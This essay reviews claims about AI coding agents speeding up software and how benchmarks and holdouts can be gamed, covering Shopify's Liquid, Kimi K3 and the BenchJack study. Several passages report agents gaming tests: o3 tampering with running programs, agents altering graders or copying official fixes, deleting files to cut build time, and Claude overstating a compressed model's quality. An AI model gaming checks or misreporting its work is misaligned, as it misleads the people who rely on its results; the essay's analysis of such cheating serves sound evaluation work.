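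The small advantages add up, and the vote gets about 56% of the hidden questions right. It would still get only 50% on new questions, because the 400 scores contain no information about them. If the attacker had kept only the best of the 400 random sets, the score would have been about 51.5%. Combining the sets therefore produces about four times as much false improvement from the same number of scores.

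An agent can inflate its hidden score in much the same way without planning such an attack, if it makes many small changes and keeps those that raise the score by luck. But many real changes, unlike random guesses, make a program better on all inputs, so the error will usually be well below the worst case.

Revealing less makes a holdout last longer. Blum and Hardt propose announcing a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeating the old one, so that a competitor can't build on small lucky gains. In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues compare each result on the visible data with the result on the hidden data. Their method returns only the visible result if the two roughly agree, and otherwise returns the hidden result with random noise added.

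Luu did something similar in the Zstd experiment. When a program failed a hidden test, he asked the agent to fix a bug without telling it which test had failed or what was wrong. He did this because agents given a specific failure tend to patch only that failure, while a vague report sometimes leads to a more general repair. A vague report also reveals very little about the holdout in each round.

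These formulas don't apply exactly to a suite of speed tests. They assume that the test cases are a random sample of real use, but BurntSushi chose ripgrep's benchmarks by hand, and nobody has a list of all the regex searches people run to sample from. A hand-picked holdout can therefore give a misleading result on its first use, before reuse has made it any less reliable.

The formulas also assume that no single test can affect the score much. With 10,000 pass/fail tests, each result changes the score by at most 0.01 percentage points, but one extreme speed ratio can greatly change a geometric mean. Speed tests are also often related. If ten of them search the same text for similar patterns, one trick may speed up all ten, so they provide less evidence than ten independent tests would.

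Speed suites are also small. With the 25 benchmarks in BurntSushi's ripgrep article, the error √(k/n) reaches 1 after 25 rounds, which means that a pass rate could be completely wrong. Luu reports only two overall holdout results for the regex engine, one from before the announcement and one from after it, so the holdout had probably lost little of its reliability. If he had told the agent its holdout score every night for another month, he would have needed a new holdout.

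## Are the real performance gains as easy as the essay says?

Luu gives much less evidence for real speedups than for fake ones, and relies mainly on his argument about cost. Public cases show that agents can find real speedups cheaply, but turning them into code that people use has taken more human work than Luu suggests.

### When specialized code pays

A general-purpose library has to work reasonably well for everyone, while a program written for one job can leave out whatever that job doesn't need. But somebody has to pay for writing the custom program. Bing's custom compilers were worth their cost because the search index was so large. Luu says a normal project would have used an interpreter or ordinary code instead.

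Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on servers that search text. If a custom regex engine makes the searches 7% faster, the gain Luu got on a representative set of his own searches, the company saves about $6,500 a year. That wouldn't pay an engineer for long, but the project makes sense if an agent can write the engine for a few hundred dollars. With a server bill of $50 million, the same 7% saves over $3 million a year, which would have justified hiring an engineer to write the engine even before agents existed.

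FRE's machine-code mode, which is slow to prepare a pattern, involves a similar trade-off within a single search. If preparation takes c seconds and the search then runs k times as fast, the mode saves time only when the ordinary search would take longer than

c / (1 − 1/k) seconds

With three seconds of preparation and a threefold speedup, the break-even point is 4.5 seconds. With a speedup of only 7%, it's 46 seconds. To avoid the wait, Luu suggests starting the search with the ordinary engine, preparing the faster code in the background and switching over when it's ready.

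Luu claims that agents make specialized code "many orders of magnitude" cheaper, but he gives no prices. His July tests of coding agents allow a rough check. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged $24.21 and just under 17 minutes per run, or about $86 an hour. An agent working at that rate for a month would cost about $62,000. Google had estimated that the regex library Eddie Aftandilian wanted would take two engineer-years. At an assumed $400,000 per engineer-year, the library would cost $800,000, about 13 times as much as the month of agent work.

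FRE may have cost far less than $62,000, since Luu used a different model and may not have paid list prices. But "many orders of magnitude" fits a job that takes an agent an hour better than one that takes a month. Costs can also get out of hand. Luu describes how Dennis Snell gave an agent what he expected to be a small task and let it run for a few days. Codex told him it had used $60 million worth of tokens, then said $200,000 when he asked again. (His employer had an unlimited deal.)

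*AI Agents Speed Up GPU Kernels 1.81x with Scaffolding*, a summary of a study that used KernelBench, supports Luu's argument for small jobs. It concludes that agents are a better choice than human engineers for niches worth less than about $500, but not for work at the scale of billions. The researchers added that their agents' kernels were never as novel or sophisticated as top experts' best open-source kernels. The study didn't compare the agents with human engineers, and some of its tasks were flawed, so the boundary between the two kinds of work is only a rough estimate.

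### Shopify's template engine

The best-known public example of a speedup by an agent comes from the e-commerce company Shopify. Its chief executive, Tobias Lütke, created Liquid in 2005, a template engine that fills in the blanks in a web page with data such as product names and prices. In March 2026, he had a coding agent try to make Liquid faster.

He used a variant of autoresearch, a method that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy developed for training language models. The agent thinks of a possible improvement, tries it, measures the result and moves on to the next idea. According to an article on DEV Community, the benchmark ran a real Shopify theme on data like that of actual shops. Before timing a change, the script ran Liquid's 974 existing tests and discarded the change if any failed.

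After about 120 experiments, Lütke announced that Liquid was 53% faster and made 61% fewer memory allocations. The 53% refers to the combined time for reading a template and filling it in. If that time fell by 53%, Liquid became 2.1 times as fast. Willison (2026), in *Shopify/liquid*, called the improvement truly impressive for code that hundreds of people had been improving for 20 years.

The individual changes were small. One replaced a regex search with a search for a single byte, which cut the time for reading templates by about 12%. Another stored the text form of every whole number from 0 to 999 so that Liquid didn't have to recreate it each time. This avoided 267 allocations per page in the benchmark, but it doesn't speed up pages without such numbers. Lütke called the result "probably somewhat overfit" in a post that Shopify's engineering blog quotes, though he also thought it contained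 amazing ideas.

An outside programmer later timed only one part of his version, the tokenizer, which splits a template into plain text and commands (jg-rp, 2026, *Another template tokenizer implementation*).

| Tokenizer | Time per run |
|---|---|
| Liquid 5.12.0 | 376 microseconds |
| Lütke's version | 219 microseconds |
| jg-rp's version | 196 microseconds |

So Lütke's tokenizer was 1.7 times as fast as the released one, and there was still room for improvement. These measurements used YJIT, an optional part of Ruby that translates programs into machine code as they run. jg-rp reports that without YJIT, neither Lütke's tokenizer nor the one in 5.12.0 was faster than the method Liquid used in version 5.6.0. Anyone running Ruby without YJIT might therefore have gained nothing over 5.6.0 from this part of the work.

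Lütke submitted his changes as a pull request, a proposal to add code to a project. Version 5.12.0 came out six days after his announcement, but NewReleases' *gems liquid 5.12.0* doesn't list his changes. In early April, jg-rp was still timing his changes as a separate version. That same week, cpakman (2026), in *Performance*, proposed a much smaller set of changes to the same kind of code, which made Liquid's main version 11% faster, so much of the slow code was evidently still there. Lütke (2026) released another version, *liquid 5.13.0*, on 29 June, but it's unclear whether it contains the agent's work.

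Projects can have good reasons to leave out a real speedup. Lütke's proposal contained 93 commits (separately recorded changes), and somebody has to understand and maintain any code added to a library that Shopify's customers depend on. An agent can produce such changes in two days, but reviewing them properly could easily take longer. Luu similarly complains in a footnote that someone can spend seconds generating something that takes others minutes to hours to understand.

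### Speedups that people use

An engineer on Shopify's Polaris team, which makes components for the company's user interfaces, had more success with a less glamorous problem. Every small change triggered about 30 minutes of automatic checks. The engineer first asked an agent to fix this in one go, suggesting new libraries or Rust and adding "MAKE NO MISTAKES", but the result didn't build.

The engineer then built a tool that ran an agent in a loop to reduce one measure, the components' 19.1-second build time. The agent found that one process built everything in full before passing it to another program, which compiled it again from source. It also found that a conversion step went through all 580 component files when only 105 needed it. The build became 65% faster.

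Some of the agent's other ideas were useless, such as sometimes removing a lot of files, which made the build faster but wasn't acceptable. The engineer threw out these hacks and kept the rest. The blog post gives the 65% figure before it mentions this cleanup, so the final gain may have been smaller. But the repeated compilation wasted time, and removing it speeds up every later build, whatever the components contain.

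This case fits Luu's argument about cost well. The engineer writes that no team would plan to spend three months reducing build time by 30%, because new features always seem more urgent. Even a company that could afford the work might never do it, while an agent can do it in the background.

Google has reported gains on a much larger scale. In May 2025, its AI lab, Google DeepMind, announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. One result was a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Google said the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. That percentage is tiny compared with the gains claimed in launch posts, but it's worth a great deal at Google's size.

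AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which reduced their training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel originally took up a little over 5% of the training time. The speedup was real, but anyone who heard only the first figure would overestimate the benefit. Google is the only source for all of these numbers, but it measured the effect on its own operations as well as in an isolated test.

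Shopify's search system may be a comparable case. *Auto-Research Loop*, a set of personal notes, reports that an automated loop raised the system's capacity from 800 to 4,200 queries a second. According to the notes, someone named Parakhin said the loop needs a well-defined measure, and this is usually one the company already uses in production. A fivefold gain in a live search system would be stronger evidence for Luu than anything in his essay, but the notes are secondhand and nobody outside Shopify can rerun the test.

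A real speedup can also worsen something the benchmark doesn't measure. In March 2026, Willison described software that a developer had built with Claude's help to run a very large language model on a personal computer. To save space, it stored most of the model's numbers in two bits each. Claude reported that the output was indistinguishable from a four-bit version's, though Willison found the description of its tests quite thin. The developer later discovered that the two-bit version couldn't reliably make correctly formatted requests to other programs (tool calls), and switched to four bits, which still worked, at 4.36 tokens a second.

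### Luu's WebAssembly tests

Luu's own tests from the summer of 2026 are less encouraging. He wanted to know whether "caveman mode", an instruction to write in very few words, made agents cheaper without making them worse. One of his tasks was to speed up a non-trivial algorithm in WebAssembly, a low-level code format that web browsers can run. After 50 runs with GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting, the average results were:

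| | Speedup | Cost per run | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 1.01 | $24.21 | 16 min 52 s |
| Caveman mode | 1.03 | $17.97 | 13 min 46 s |

A speedup of 1.00 means no change. Individual runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.075. The average of 50 runs has a standard error of 0.075/√50, or about 0.011, so the 1.01 is hard to distinguish from no improvement. If the results roughly follow a bell curve, about 45% of the ordinary runs made the code slower.

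Luu writes that much better results are possible for the algorithm, and he would expect them from someone who worked by hand or gave the agent detailed instructions. More computing effort didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, did steadily worse on this task as its effort setting went up. The best average Luu reports for any GPT model and setting he initially tested was 1.055.

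Luu spent about 15 seconds writing the prompt that created this benchmark and advises against reading much into the results. But he checked the outliers for cheating and found none, and the slowest results were still slow when he reran them on a quiet machine. The tests are small and informal, but they are among the few public results showing how often an honest attempt at optimization achieves nothing, because people who announce a speedup rarely mention the attempts that failed.

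These runs were also much shorter than the projects at Shopify. Each agent got one prompt and worked for about 15 minutes, whereas Lütke's agent tried about 120 ideas and could discard the bad ones. If 50 attempts had the same average and spread as Luu's ordinary runs, the best would typically be about 1.18 times as fast as the original, and all 50 would cost around $1,200. This assumes that the differences between runs come from the code and that the timings are good enough to identify the best version. If so, running an agent in a loop can be useful even if most attempts achieve nothing.

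The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's figures on its own agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how much coding agents were speeding up the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. Speed is very important in this software, but the 25% covers writing it in general, not optimizing it specifically.

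OpenAI's agents are improving quickly. Between March and October, the share of tasks they completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. But they can be expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day.

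A success rate of 25% can be excellent or useless, depending on how much work it takes to recognize a failure. If an attempt costs $20 and an automatic test reliably rejects the bad ones, a success costs $80 on average. If an engineer has to spend two hours checking each attempt, a success also takes eight hours of the engineer's time. Luu similarly says in his July post that an agent that solved a serious open problem in mathematics once in 100 tries would be wonderful, even if the other 99 answers were gibberish.

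### Why some attempts succeed

The successful projects had a good way to reject bad changes before anyone relied on them. Lütke had 974 tests that people had written over many years for other purposes. Willison thinks the work would have been impossible without them. Google could watch its own data centers. The Polaris engineer could see that deleting files was unacceptable, which measuring build time would not have shown.

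It also helped that the measured task was close to the real one. The Polaris build was the process that kept the engineer waiting, so the agent could fake a gain only by breaking the build. Liquid's theme benchmark was realistic but covered only a sample of what shops do, and Lütke suspected some overfitting. Rebar was even less representative of the searches that FRE's users would run.

People contributed more to these projects than Luu did to FRE. His essay mentions Jay Stelly, a programmer who recently needed more than 20 rounds with a language model to get SIMD code as good as he wanted. Luu says agents can partly compensate by trying far more optimizations than a person could. But if he leaves one of his loops alone for several days, it usually does much less useful work than if he checks on it daily.

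Luu's most impressive result with agents required regular attention too. He had them build a program that plays the board game Azul, although he knew nothing about such programs. Every approach the agents suggested on their own failed. Luu spent about five hours, mostly looking at data and correcting the agents' course, to make the program better than any human. After about 20 hours, it was far stronger than any other available Azul program, and the world champion thought it was probably the better player. The gain was in playing strength rather than speed, but Luu had to solve the same problem of overfitting. At one stage, new versions could easily learn to beat all their predecessors without getting any better against other opponents.

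Twenty hours is very little for such a result, which supports Luu's view that agents have greatly reduced the effort expert work takes. But a fake speedup takes only a few minutes of typing. Agents have probably reduced the effort of faking even more, because nobody has to look at the data to produce a fake.

### Gains that nobody announces

Shopify has reported some of the quiet improvements that Luu has in mind. The company has an internal channel where employees share their successes with autoresearch, and its engineering blog mentions unit tests that run 300 times faster, interface components that load 20% faster, and shorter build times for several projects. But because the channel is for successes, we can't tell from it how often the method works. The blog also doesn't give starting times for these examples, and a 300-fold speedup saves a developer very little time if the test only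 took three seconds before.

Outsiders can't infer such gains from a company's spending either. A lower server bill may come from better code, cheaper hardware or fewer customers. The bill may also rise after code improves, since companies often use more computing power when each task gets cheaper. In an earlier report from September, OpenAI warned that its overall progress probably wouldn't increase as much as the amount of code its researchers write or the number of experiments they run, because AI research has many other bottlenecks.

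Outside testers may be unable to check a gain that companies announce. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports that the chip maker AMD used OpenAI's models to design circuits. PPA stands for power, performance and area, so the 14% isn't simply a gain in speed. Reviewers will be able to time the chip when it goes on sale, but they won't be able to compare it with the version AMD would have designed without AI.

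A company can assess its own software much better by sending a random half of its users' requests to the old version and the other half to the new one, then comparing how much processor time each half takes. If the new version needs 10% less processor time over several weeks of normal use, with no increase in errors, the gain is real for that company whatever a benchmark shows. Publishing the results would let outsiders judge Luu's claim about quiet gains without seeing the code.

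## Does the same problem affect the scores of AI models?

Luu writes that everything in his essay "goes double for AI software". Companies release new AI models with benchmark scores, which customers and investors use to compare the models. A model that does well on benchmarks but worse in daily use would resemble FRE, which looked fast on rebar but was slow elsewhere. Luu's evidence for this is all anecdotal and comes mainly from one model, Kimi K3.

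The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Luu had read many comments claiming that K3 was as good as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but everyone he knew who had used it found it substantially worse than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One of his colleagues had K3 scan their company's software for vulnerabilities. It found about a quarter of those that GPT-5.6 Sol found, and none that Sol had missed.

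Luu doesn't report how many vulnerabilities there were or how often the colleague ran each model. The number of runs matters because, in Luu's July tests, results for the same model varied so much that a few runs could support almost any conclusion. He also doesn't show that Moonshot gamed a benchmark. He claims only that K3 performs worse on real tasks than its scores suggest, and acknowledges that it may be an impressive piece of engineering.

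### Kimi K3 in independent tests

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ran K3 through its Intelligence Index, a combination of nine benchmarks, the day after K3's release. K3 scored 57 and came third, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Luu's acquaintances would have predicted this order. People who called K3 as good as Fable 5 were claiming more than its score supported, so part of the gap Luu noticed was between the comments and the scores.

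Some of K3's individual results were better than Luu's account suggests. On a private test of long office tasks, which Moonshot couldn't have trained on directly, K3 came second to Fable 5. On another test of professional work, K3 had an Elo rating of 1668 against Fable 5's 1760. On the usual Elo scale, that means K3 would win about 37% of direct comparisons. Luu's colleague found that K3's only advantage was its cost, but K3 was only slightly cheaper in these tests, at $0.94 per task against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

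K3 did much worse in security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In one of them, a model is given a known vulnerability in Chrome's JavaScript engine and has to write an attack. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 failed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would probably see a smaller difference.

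These results fit the colleague's scan but not another of Luu's anecdotes. People he knows who use cheaper models to look for real security problems prefer GLM-5.2, an older open-weight model that scores worse than K3 on benchmarks but, according to Luu, works better in practice. In the government tests by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which reached only step 11 in the simulated network. Both the anecdote and the tests could be right, because attacking a known flaw takes different skills from finding an unknown one.

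*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) was more positive about K3 than Luu's acquaintances were, calling it "genuinely capable" of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. K3 may be good at some kinds of work and poor at others. If hunting for vulnerabilities is one of the things it does poorly, programmers who do that work would have a lower opinion of it.

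K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index and ranked fourth, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. This score isn't comparable to K3's earlier 57 because the index had changed in the meantime. On the newer version, K3 scored 44 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, as Schock (2026) reports in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*.

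To compare models over time, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a separate index with a fixed scale. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the results for the leading open-weight models were:

| Model | Score | First closed model at that level | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
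| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 |

Fable 5.2 led all public models with 368. When their weights came out, K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, so Moonshot had narrowed the gap. On the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

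The lag in days is based on benchmark scores. If open-weight models do relatively better on benchmarks than in use, as Luu believes, they are further behind than Raschka's figures suggest. The evidence for this is stronger for GLM-5.2 than for K3, even though Luu's contacts preferred GLM-5.2 for its practical results. GLM-5.2's developer used standard benchmarks to place its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI then ran its own software-engineering benchmark, which hadn't leaked into the training data, and found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

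### Why a score can differ from real use

A model can score well because it has access to the answers. On SWE-bench, an agent has to fix real problems in open-source software. The developers of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed that it solved 81.4% of the tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reports that about a quarter of those solutions came from looking up the official fix in the project's saved history. Without those solutions, the score would have been about 61%, or higher if the model could have solved some of those tasks without looking up the fix. Answers can also leak into the training data, and the model may then remember them.

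A developer can also train a model on many tasks that resemble a benchmark without using the benchmark's own questions. The model gets better at that kind of task but not necessarily at much else. This is hard to prove for any particular model because companies rarely publish their training data, so the best evidence covers many models at once. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that different benchmarks ranked models in contradictory ways when the models were tested as released. When every model first got the same extra training for each test, the rankings largely agreed. Much of the disagreement must therefore have come from how well each model was prepared for each test, whether or not its developer intended that.

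Max Bittker, who runs a company that builds training environments for AI models, told Luu that Chinese models do well on SWE-bench but "underperform on novel tasks". Bittker says his benchmarking gives him some statistical confidence in this, but Luu doesn't give the numbers. The pattern would fit either leaked answers or targeted training.

Sometimes the model itself cheats during the test, as many coding agents do on speed tasks. In METR's tests, for example, OpenAI's o3 interfered with programs as they ran to get a better score. The developer may publish the result in good faith, without knowing that the model cheated.

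Finally, a benchmark can measure the wrong thing. Senior SWE-Bench is supposed to reward the kind of code an experienced programmer would write. To count as "tasteful", a solution must be less than twice as long as a reference solution, among other conditions. In one task Luu examined, the reference replaced a single line, which the benchmark counts as two changes. Luu thought Claude Opus 4.7's code looked equivalent, but it failed because it was spread over several lines to make it easier to read. He doesn't know the programming language, but he thought it absurd to fail the solution for its line breaks.

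SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI published in 2024, became a standard test of coding models but had two of these problems. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Wang and colleagues instead say the audit found tests that could accept wrong solutions. The difference matters because accepting wrong solutions makes scores too high, while rejecting correct ones makes them too low. Leaked answers would mostly help the models that had seen them, so a benchmark with several such faults can score one model too high and another too low.

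### How easily can an agent cheat on these tests?

Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a tool called BenchJack to test how well popular benchmarks resist cheating. BenchJack directs a coding agent, in this case Claude Code, to study how a benchmark works and look for eight kinds of weakness that the researchers had collected from earlier incidents. The agent then tries to write a program that gets the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The program has to go through the benchmark's official procedure and may use only information and actions available to a model during a real test.

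The researchers tried it on ten benchmarks for agents, including SWE-bench Verified, and found 219 separate flaws. The cheating programs got nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten. The exception was AgentBench, where the programs cheated on fewer than 90% of the tasks.

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how easy it is to cheat, because many flaws affect only one task, while the worst affect every task. In some benchmarks, the agent works in the same environment as the program that grades it, so it can change things the grader relies on. In others, the grader accepts test results from a place where the agent could have altered them, or the agent can find the right answers. Luu's agent had a similar opportunity when it changed the interface between rebar and FRE.

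The repairs worked on only some of the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues had a second agent fix the flaws that BenchJack had found. The fixes stopped almost all of the original tricks, but BenchJack then found new ones. After one round, the number of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified was still highly vulnerable, because its basic design relies on results that the agent can change.

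The four better-designed benchmarks then went through more rounds of attack and repair. After three rounds, BenchJack could cheat on fewer than 10% of their tasks, and on none of those in WebArena, which tests agents on websites, or OSWorld, which tests them on desktop programs. BenchJack may have missed some ways to cheat. The researchers also published a checklist of 30 questions to help designers look for the same flaws before they release a benchmark.

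BenchJack's near-perfect scores are evidence about the benchmarks rather than the models, because its agent had instructions to cheat. An agent in an ordinary test is told to solve the task, but some models cheat anyway. Wang and colleagues cite METR's finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in more than 30% of runs. The BenchJack study doesn't show how many published scores are false, but it does show that a very high score on most of these benchmarks proves little until someone has checked how the agent got it.

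### Can a few tasks decide a ranking?

Even an honest score may be a poor guide to which model is better. People often sent Luu results from DeepSWE or Senior SWE-Bench to prove that their favourite model was ahead. DeepSWE put GPT-5.5 about level with the newer Fable 5 and well above Opus 4.8. Senior SWE-Bench put Fable 5 first, followed by Opus 4.8 and then GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newer model. Luu didn't find either ranking believable as a summary of the models' coding ability.

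Luu objects that only a small subset of DeepSWE's tasks separates the top models. The benchmark has 113 tasks, and each model tries each task four times. Luu writes that the best models nearly always pass most of the easy tasks and fail most of the hard ones, so the ranking depends on the few in between. He argues that changing a few tasks would put Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5, and changing a few more would put GLM-5.2 ahead of GPT-5.5 too.

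The figures he published later support this only for models with very similar scores. GPT-5.5 was about one percentage point ahead of Fable 5 at one effort setting. One point is roughly one task out of 113, so replacing a single task could reverse their order. GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.8 was much larger, at 67% to 54%. Their results differed on 79 of the 113 tasks, with GPT-5.5 doing better on 57 and Opus 4.8 on 22.

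A gap of 13 points is worth about 14.7 tasks. The most that one replacement can change the gap by is two tasks, if GPT-5.5 always passed the old task and Opus 4.8 always failed it, and the new one has the opposite result. Reversing the order would therefore take at least seven or eight replacements. If the models win by similar margins, GPT-5.5's typical lead on a task it wins is

14.7 / (57 − 22) ≈ 0.42 tasks

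Replacing a typical GPT-5.5 win with a typical Opus 4.8 win then changes the gap by 0.84 tasks, so closing the gap would take about 18 replacements, which is more than "a few".

Luck doesn't explain the gap either. If the two models were equally good at the kind of task in DeepSWE, a split as uneven as 57 to 22 would come up only about once in 10,000 times, so GPT-5.5 is almost certainly better at that kind of task.

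Luu's stronger argument is that nobody knows whether these tasks resemble a given programmer's work. He uses coding agents mainly for Rust, but only four of the 79 tasks were in Rust, and one of those vaguely resembled something he had done in the past year. DeepSWE and Senior SWE-Bench rank the models differently, but both rankings can be right for different kinds of work. In Luu's own small tests, the models placed roughly as they do on DeepSWE in an optimization task, and as they do on Senior SWE-Bench in a game-playing task.

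Senior SWE-Bench has more trouble with noise. It runs each model only once per task, and a language model decides whether the code is tasteful. Luu had an agent repeat the grading ten times on the same solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, and the verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time. When GPT-5.6 Sol did the grading instead, it judged fewer than half as many solutions tasteful. The length limit adds to the noise, since one solution by GLM-5.2 passed with 121 lines and would have failed with 122. Yet people discuss differences as small as 25.0% versus 24.4% as if they were meaningful.

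Aaron Levin, who used to run a model-testing team at Anthropic, reviewed Luu's reasoning and agreed with it. But Luu also notes that Anthropic's business grew much faster than OpenAI's while GPT-5.5 was beating the Opus models on most of these benchmarks, which makes it less likely that companies gain much from gaming them. If customers mostly ignore the rankings, a false score does less harm than a false speedup that persuades someone to switch libraries.

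### The case for benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, co-author of *The Ladder*, accepts most of these criticisms but still defends benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes his view of them as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that if progress in AI is real, benchmarks must have worked in some sense, because the field has advanced mainly through competition for better scores.

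His best example is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that researchers used throughout the 2010s to compare image-recognition models. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other collections too, although in theory years of competition on the same public test should have produced models that fitted that test and little else. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, the ranking was the same.

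The scores themselves didn't carry over. A model that labels 80% of the pictures correctly in one collection may label far fewer correctly in another, even a similar one. Hardt concludes that the ranking is the useful part of a benchmark's results. FRE's ranking didn't carry over either, because it was no longer ahead of the Rust crate on the holdout.

Hardt thinks language models have weakened the old protection. Researchers used to train competing models on the same data, but each company now trains on its own mixture of internet text, and some mixtures contain more material that resembles the test. Hardt compares this to a weaker student cramming for the exam.

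When a benchmark combines many tests into one ranking, the order of two models can also depend on which other models are included. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place in five tests. Model A beats model B in three tests and loses the other two, so A's average place is 1.4 and B's is 1.6. Then a weaker model, C, is added. It comes last in the first three tests but places between B and A in the other two. A's average place is now 1.8 while B's is still 1.6, so B leads, although neither A nor B has changed. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, adding weak models has this effect on popular benchmarks too, and rankings are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes when the tests are more varied.

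Models are also becoming too good for people to grade. Other models can do the grading, but they favour their own answers. Statistical methods can partly correct for this bias with a few human judgements. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best such method helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

Hardt's remedy for cramming is to give every model the same training for a test before it takes the test, as in *Train-before-Test*. This brought the rankings into agreement. It also showed that a single factor accounts for most of the differences in the models' scores, so someone who knows how good a model is overall can predict fairly well how it will do on each test. That is good evidence that benchmarks, taken together, measure some kind of general ability.

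But the method measures what a model could do after extra training, while most customers use models as they come, so a model that is unprepared for their kind of work really is worse for them. Equal training also wouldn't stop an agent from altering the grader or make a badly chosen task more useful. Artificial Analysis (2026) has taken a different approach. It announced in October that most of its Intelligence Index now uses private datasets, which makes leaks less likely but means that outsiders can't check the questions.

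The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* suggests that critics who raise statistical objections to benchmarks and defenders who point to their practical successes are both right, because they want different things from a score. A researcher who wants to know which of two methods is more promising can tolerate scores that are too high, as long as they are too high for both, but a customer who needs a model to find most of the vulnerabilities in a program can't rely on a score that is too high.

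Luu and most people whose judgement he trusts ignore the headline scores, but he concedes in a footnote that there are exceptions, who follow a great many benchmarks for their work. Bittker, for example, seems to know every public benchmark and, according to Luu, can apparently predict what users will think of a new model a couple of weeks after its release. Luu thinks this takes far too much time for anyone who just wants to choose a model.

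## How can a reader tell a real speedup from a fake one?

Few people have time to follow benchmarks as closely as Bittker does, but a single speed claim is easier to check. Some checks take a few minutes with the announcement and a calculator. Others require running the program, and the most reliable one requires using it for real work. Each check misses some kinds of fake speedup, so it makes sense to use several, starting with the quickest and stopping as soon as the claim fails one.

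### Checks that only require reading

The quickest check is to compare the result with the hardware's limits, as Nvidia's researchers did with kernels. The popular table of performance figures in Luu's exercises fails this check. It lists 8 GiB a second for reading a solid-state disk in order, measured on a Google cloud machine with eight disks. According to Google, the eight disks together deliver at most 5,000 MiB a second, so the table's figure is 1.6 times the maximum. The benchmark reads the same 1 GiB file over and over, so most of the data comes from a copy in memory. Luu says he knows nothing about disk performance, but he could check the figure by looking up Google's limit.

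Checking whether a claimed speedup is implausibly large catches only extreme fakes. *I don't care that it's X times faster*, a post on news.jamesst.one, treats a claimed 500-fold speedup as grounds to suspect a faulty benchmark, but a doubling as much more believable. That's reasonable when a reader has only a headline, but FRE's false 1.4-fold lead would have passed easily.

A reader can next check the individual test results, because a few tests can distort an overall score. ClickBench runs 43 queries on a large table of web traffic, and a database that was the fastest on every query would get the best possible score, 1. In *Lies, Damn Lies and Database Benchmarks*, Pechkurov describes a run in which the database CrateDB scored 17.5. It had failed 5 of the queries, and ClickBench penalizes failures heavily, so the score is a poor guide to CrateDB's speed on the other 38. A fake speedup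 can also distort an average. FRE's shortcut for the pattern that matches a whole text would probably stand out as one enormous ratio among ordinary ones, but tuning that helps many tests a little would not stand out.

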